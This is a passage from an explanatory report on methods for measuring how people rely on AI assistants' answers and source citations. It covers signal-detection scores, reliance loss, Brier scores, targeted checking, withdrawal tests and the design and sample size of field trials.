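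For Kim and colleagues' three displays, d′ is −0.33 with neither links nor an explanation, 0.15 with links, and 0.10 with both. The corresponding values of c are −0.61, −0.55 and −0.79. Adding an explanation to the links therefore hardly changed people's ability to spot wrong answers, but it made them more willing to accept both right and wrong answers.

Those figures describe whole groups. Each participant saw only one right and one wrong answer with each display, so an individual's acceptance rate could only be 0 or 100 percent, and z is infinite at both. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a correction that adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of answers, so someone who accepts four out of four gets a rate of 4.5 ÷ 5, or 90 percent. The correction keeps z finite, but a score based on four answers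 is still mostly noise.

Berger and colleagues analysed over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting false headlines. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 34 percent of the time if it was right and 20 percent if it was wrong. Applying the formulas to those averages gives a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6.

People in these experiments therefore judged the advice poorly and were reluctant to take it, although the AI was right 77 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues' participants were more inclined to take advice. The difference may be because several of the ten datasets come from experiments in which people answered alone before they saw the advice.

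### What a first answer adds

When someone accepts a right answer, she may have known it already. Schemmer and colleagues deal with this by asking people to answer alone, see the advice and then answer again. They calculate two rates:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong

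In the experiment, self-reliance was 71.9 percent without highlighting, meaning people gave in to wrong advice 28 percent of the time. They switched to right advice 30 percent of the time, so they could barely tell good advice from bad. With highlighting, they gave in to wrong advice 31 percent of the time and switched to right advice 39 percent of the time.

These rates exclude every case in which the person and the AI gave the same answer, about two thirds of the cases in Berger and colleagues' data. They therefore omit people who hold a false belief and hear an assistant confirm it, though a citation might make that belief harder to change. Researchers can detect this effect by asking people how confident they are before and after they see the answer.

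Asking participants for a first answer also changes the task, because people usually consult an assistant when they have no answer yet, and having to give one makes them think. Bo and colleagues wanted that effect because they were imitating people who already care about a problem. They argue that showing advice alongside the question can exaggerate overreliance. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review asked for a first answer, so the results of those experiments may not apply to someone who types a question and reads the reply. A study could ask a random half of its participants for a first answer and check whether the other half accept more wrong answers from the assistant.

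### Comparing people with an ideal user

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with an imaginary user who makes the best use of the same information. This measures how much better people could have done, which acceptance rates don't show. The comparison covers cases where the person's first answer differs from the AI's, and it separates two kinds of loss. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong questions.

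Suppose a user and an assistant disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions. On 50 of them the cited passage supports the assistant's answer, and the assistant is right on 45. On the other 50 the passage doesn't support it, and the assistant is right on 15.

- Always following the assistant gives 60 right answers. Never following it gives 40. The better of these is the baseline.
- The ideal user follows the assistant only when the passage supports it, and gets 45 + 35 = 80 right.
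- The real user follows it on 40 of the supported answers and 30 of the unsupported ones. On average she gets 60 right, no more than if she had followed it blindly.
- An ideal user who also had to follow it 70 times would choose all 50 supported answers and 20 of the others, and would get 72 right.

The real user falls 20 answers short of the ideal. Following the assistant too often accounts for 8 of them (80 − 72), and following it on the wrong questions accounts for the other 12 (72 − 60). A general warning might reduce the first loss. To reduce the second, the display has to help her notice which passages support their answers.

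Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on law school admission questions. The original researchers had suspected that explanations caused overreliance. People did follow the AI more often than the ideal user would have, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of their loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions.

They also reanalysed an experiment on fake hotel reviews. According to Berger and colleagues, the AI was right 87 percent of the time and people alone 51 percent. The ideal user could do only slightly better than someone who always followed the AI, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people and AI do better together. A study of source displays needs questions on which readers can sometimes tell that the assistant is wrong.

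The ideal user's performance is hard to calculate when every question is different, because nobody knows exactly how often the assistant is right on each kind of question. Guo and colleagues therefore estimate a range. They calculate the upper limit as if the ideal user had known the collected answers in advance, and the lower limit by grouping similar questions.

Berger and colleagues offer a more practical comparison. A person and an AI answer separately, and a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides when they disagree. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 points, though it needed the second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases.

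### Scoring users' confidence

The Brier score, described earlier for models, also works for people if researchers ask them how likely each answer is to be right. ffrench-Constant and colleagues note that it is a proper scoring rule, so people get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. Lower scores are better, and someone who thinks an answer has a 70 percent chance of being right can expect a score of 0.21 if she says so and 0.30 if she claims to be certain. Researchers can therefore pay people by their scores without encouraging them to exaggerate.

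The score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose an assistant is right 80 percent of the time. One user gives every answer an 80 percent chance of being right. She is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.16. Another user gives every right answer 90 percent and every wrong one 60 percent. She is badly calibrated, because the answers she rates at 60 percent are never right, but she gets a better score of 0.08 because she is much better at spotting errors. If a study reported only calibration, the first user would look better.

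*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports confidence scores for people who were right 49.9 percent of the time. Their average calibration error was 15.8 points, and their Brier score was 0.253, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always stating 50 percent confidence. Adjusting their scores with software cut the calibration error to 3.8 points but improved the Brier score only to 0.222. The adjustment brought their overall confidence closer to their accuracy but added no information about which answers were wrong.

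A well-calibrated display doesn't guarantee well-calibrated users. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) describes one study in which showing an AI's confidence helped people whether or not the figures were calibrated, and a theoretical explanation, which is that people know things the AI doesn't. Suppose answers labelled "80%" are right 80 percent of the time overall, but 95 percent of the time when they fit what the user already believes and 50 percent when they don't. The label is then far too high when the user has to choose between the assistant's answer and their own. To detect this, researchers have to record the user's own confidence and check the label separately for answers that fit the user's beliefs and answers that don't.

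### Whether people check the right answers

The number of links people open doesn't show whether they open them when it matters. A better measure is targeted checking:

targeted checking = share of wrong answers checked − share of right answers checked

When Kim and colleagues showed links without an explanation, people opened one for 27.9 percent of wrong answers and 28.2 percent of right ones. Targeted checking, the first rate minus the second, was −0.3 points. It was −2.9 points when an explanation accompanied the links. People had no useful sense of when to check, so links probably helped mainly through what people found when they opened them.

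Follow-up questions followed a different pattern. Participants could write a question they would like to ask next, and with links alone they did so for 47.1 percent of wrong answers and 34.4 percent of right ones. They could already have read the sources by then, and some had probably noticed a conflict. A study should therefore record the order of events, because a click shows that a participant decided to look at a source, and a later question may reflect what they found there.

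Targeted checking doesn't account for what is at stake. Someone who checks every answer about medicines and none about films may score zero and still be behaving sensibly, so researchers could give more weight to errors that would do more harm. Some checks are also useless because no result would change what the person does. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested this with language models that had to decide when to test an unreliable partner. In one set of scenarios, the models paid for 108 unnecessary tests, 61 of which would have been useless even if free because they would not have reduced later costs. Similarly, a person who opens a fifth copy of the same press release learns nothing new, but researchers who count clicks would record this as careful checking.

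Most experiments let people only agree or disagree with an answer. *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) added the option of looking the answer up later. Participants gained points for relying on a right answer, lost points for relying on a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost points for looking it up. They saw only the opening words of each answer, such as "I'm certain it's", so they had to decide from the wording alone. They relied less on moderately confident phrases from an assistant that usually sounded certain than on the same phrases from one that usually sounded unsure. Researchers therefore can't assume that a phrase tested in one product will have the same effect in another.

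### Testing for dependence

To measure how strongly a signal influences people, researchers can show everyone the same answer and randomly vary the signal, for example by swapping a well-known publisher's name for an obscure one. The difference in how often people accept the answer is the signal's effect. A large effect can be reasonable if the label is usually right.

In a stricter test, people use an accurate confidence label for several weeks and then see one that contradicts the evidence in front of them. For example, the assistant might show "high confidence" on an answer of 21 days, beside a quoted passage that gives 30 days. If they accept such answers more often than people who have never had the label, they have begun to rely on the label instead of reading the evidence.

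A withdrawal test measures what people can do once the help is gone. It needs a test beforehand and a comparison group:

effect of the display = (score after − score before) with the display − (score after − score before) without it

If scores fall from 70 to 64 percent in the group with the display and from 70 to 67 percent in the other group, the display accounts for 3 points of the fall. The remaining 3 points could come from boredom or a harder second test. Removing only the display tests dependence on the signal. Most existing withdrawal studies have instead removed the whole assistant, which tests dependence on the assistant. Paying people for right answers helps to separate those who can't do the task from those who aren't trying, and retesting them some weeks later shows whether a loss lasts.

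In the test, participants should judge sources they haven't seen before. These could be 20 web pages, half of them unreliable, with no ratings on display. Participants should be free to search for a site's owner, because good judges of sources often look beyond the page. The pages also mustn't be too hard to judge, because people who start at chance can't get measurably worse. The Italians whom Loru and colleagues asked to judge news sites did little better than chance.

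Researchers can also measure the range of sources people consult. A plain count of websites can mislead, so a better measure allows for how often people visit each one:

effective number of sites = 1 ÷ sum of (each site's share of visits)²

Someone who makes 10 of her 20 visits to one site and the other 10 to ten different sites has used 11 sites, but the effective number of sites is 3.6. A count of the pages she visited that the assistant hadn't offered is also useful, since only those take her outside its selection. A wide range isn't always good, because someone who reads only the Mayo Clinic's site may be better informed than someone who reads the sites of ten supplement shops.

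None of these tests detects errors that many users share. To measure those, researchers can calculate the chance that two randomly chosen users give the same wrong answer to a question. If each user is wrong 10 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, two users will both be wrong on about 1 percent of questions. If both copy an assistant that is wrong 10 percent of the time, they will both be wrong on 10 percent of questions, though neither user is less accurate.

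Hard questions also produce shared errors, so this test needs a comparison group without the assistant. In Berger and colleagues' data, the person breaking the tie had not seen the AI's answer and decided against it only 47 percent of the time when it was wrong. People and AI systems evidently find some of the same cases difficult. Only shared errors beyond those in the comparison group count as evidence of dependence.

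### A trial with real users

One field trial could include most of these measures. Suppose an assistant currently shows small numbered links. The company randomly assigns half of its participating users to see the supporting passage beside each claim, while the other half keeps the links. Each person keeps the same display for six months, so habits have time to form.

During the trial, the company draws a random sample of factual questions. Independent graders, who don't know which display the user saw, decide whether the assistant answered each one correctly. Soon after some of these answers, the assistant asks the user what she now believes and how sure she is. It should do this rarely, because frequent questions would make people more careful than usual. The company also records which sources people open and what they ask next.

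The researchers should state in advance which main outcomes they will measure, including how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. At the start, a smaller group of paid volunteers judges unfamiliar sources without help. At the end, the company removes the passages for a random half of the people who had them. The volunteers repeat the test then and again a month later.

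The number of wrong answers determines how large the trial has to be. To detect a fall in the share that users accept from *p*₁ to *p*₂, each group needs about this many:

wrong answers per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect (80 percent power). For a fall from 78 to 68 percent, about the effect links had in Kim and colleagues' experiment, the formula gives 305 wrong answers per group. Common corrections raise this slightly, so a researcher might plan for 315. If only 5 percent of the assistant's answers are wrong, each group needs about 6,300 graded answers. Detecting a fall half as large takes over 23,000 per group.

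The trial needs more answers still if the same people contribute several each, because one person's decisions resemble one another. Most of Kim and colleagues' participants, for instance, never opened a source, while some always did. The usual adjustment multiplies the total by:

1 + (wrong answers per user − 1) × correlation between one user's decisions

With four wrong answers per user and a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 1.9, so each group needs about 12,000 answers instead of 6,300. If only one user in ten replies when asked what she believes, the company has to ask about 120,000 times in each group, or 240,000 times in all. A company with a widely used assistant could do that, but the people who reply may be more careful than those who don't.

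### Planted errors and company data

Researchers can make a trial much smaller by planting errors. If half the answers are wrong, 630 answers per group include the 315 wrong ones needed. But people who notice that an assistant is often wrong may start checking more than they normally would, and invented errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Kim and colleagues got their wrong answers by asking ChatGPT to explain why a wrong answer was correct. A more realistic method is to collect an assistant's real mistakes and show them to volunteers, mixed with right answers in closer to the usual proportion.

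Planting errors in answers to people who haven't agreed to take part would be hard to defend. Someone who asks about a drug dose might act on a wrong answer before seeing the correction. Volunteers can agree in advance to receive some wrong answers without knowing which, though this too will make them more alert. Researchers should correct every error afterwards. Kim and colleagues reminded participants at the end that some answers might have been inaccurate.

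Researchers can run some tests without false answers, as Zhou and colleagues did by hiding the answers. They can also keep a correct answer but replace its link with an irrelevant one, to test whether people notice a bad citation. This is less dangerous than showing someone a false dose, but it could still lead them to reject good advice, so it also requires volunteers and harmless topics.

The company that runs an assistant holds most of the data a field trial needs. Outside researchers would have to know what each user saw, which pages the assistant retrieved but didn't cite, and which version of the model wrote the answer. Without the version, they could mistake the effects of a model update for a change in users' habits. People's questions can reveal illnesses and debts, so the researchers might have to work inside the company's systems with names removed. Their agreement with the company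 should let them publish whatever they find, because the company has little reason to publicise that a display people like lets more errors through.

Researchers can do part of this without a company's help. Agarwal and Sen used a browser extension to remove Google's AI Overviews for some people, and a similar extension could hide citations or add passages. It would miss people who use phone apps or are unwilling to install it, and it couldn't reveal the pages that an assistant found and left out.
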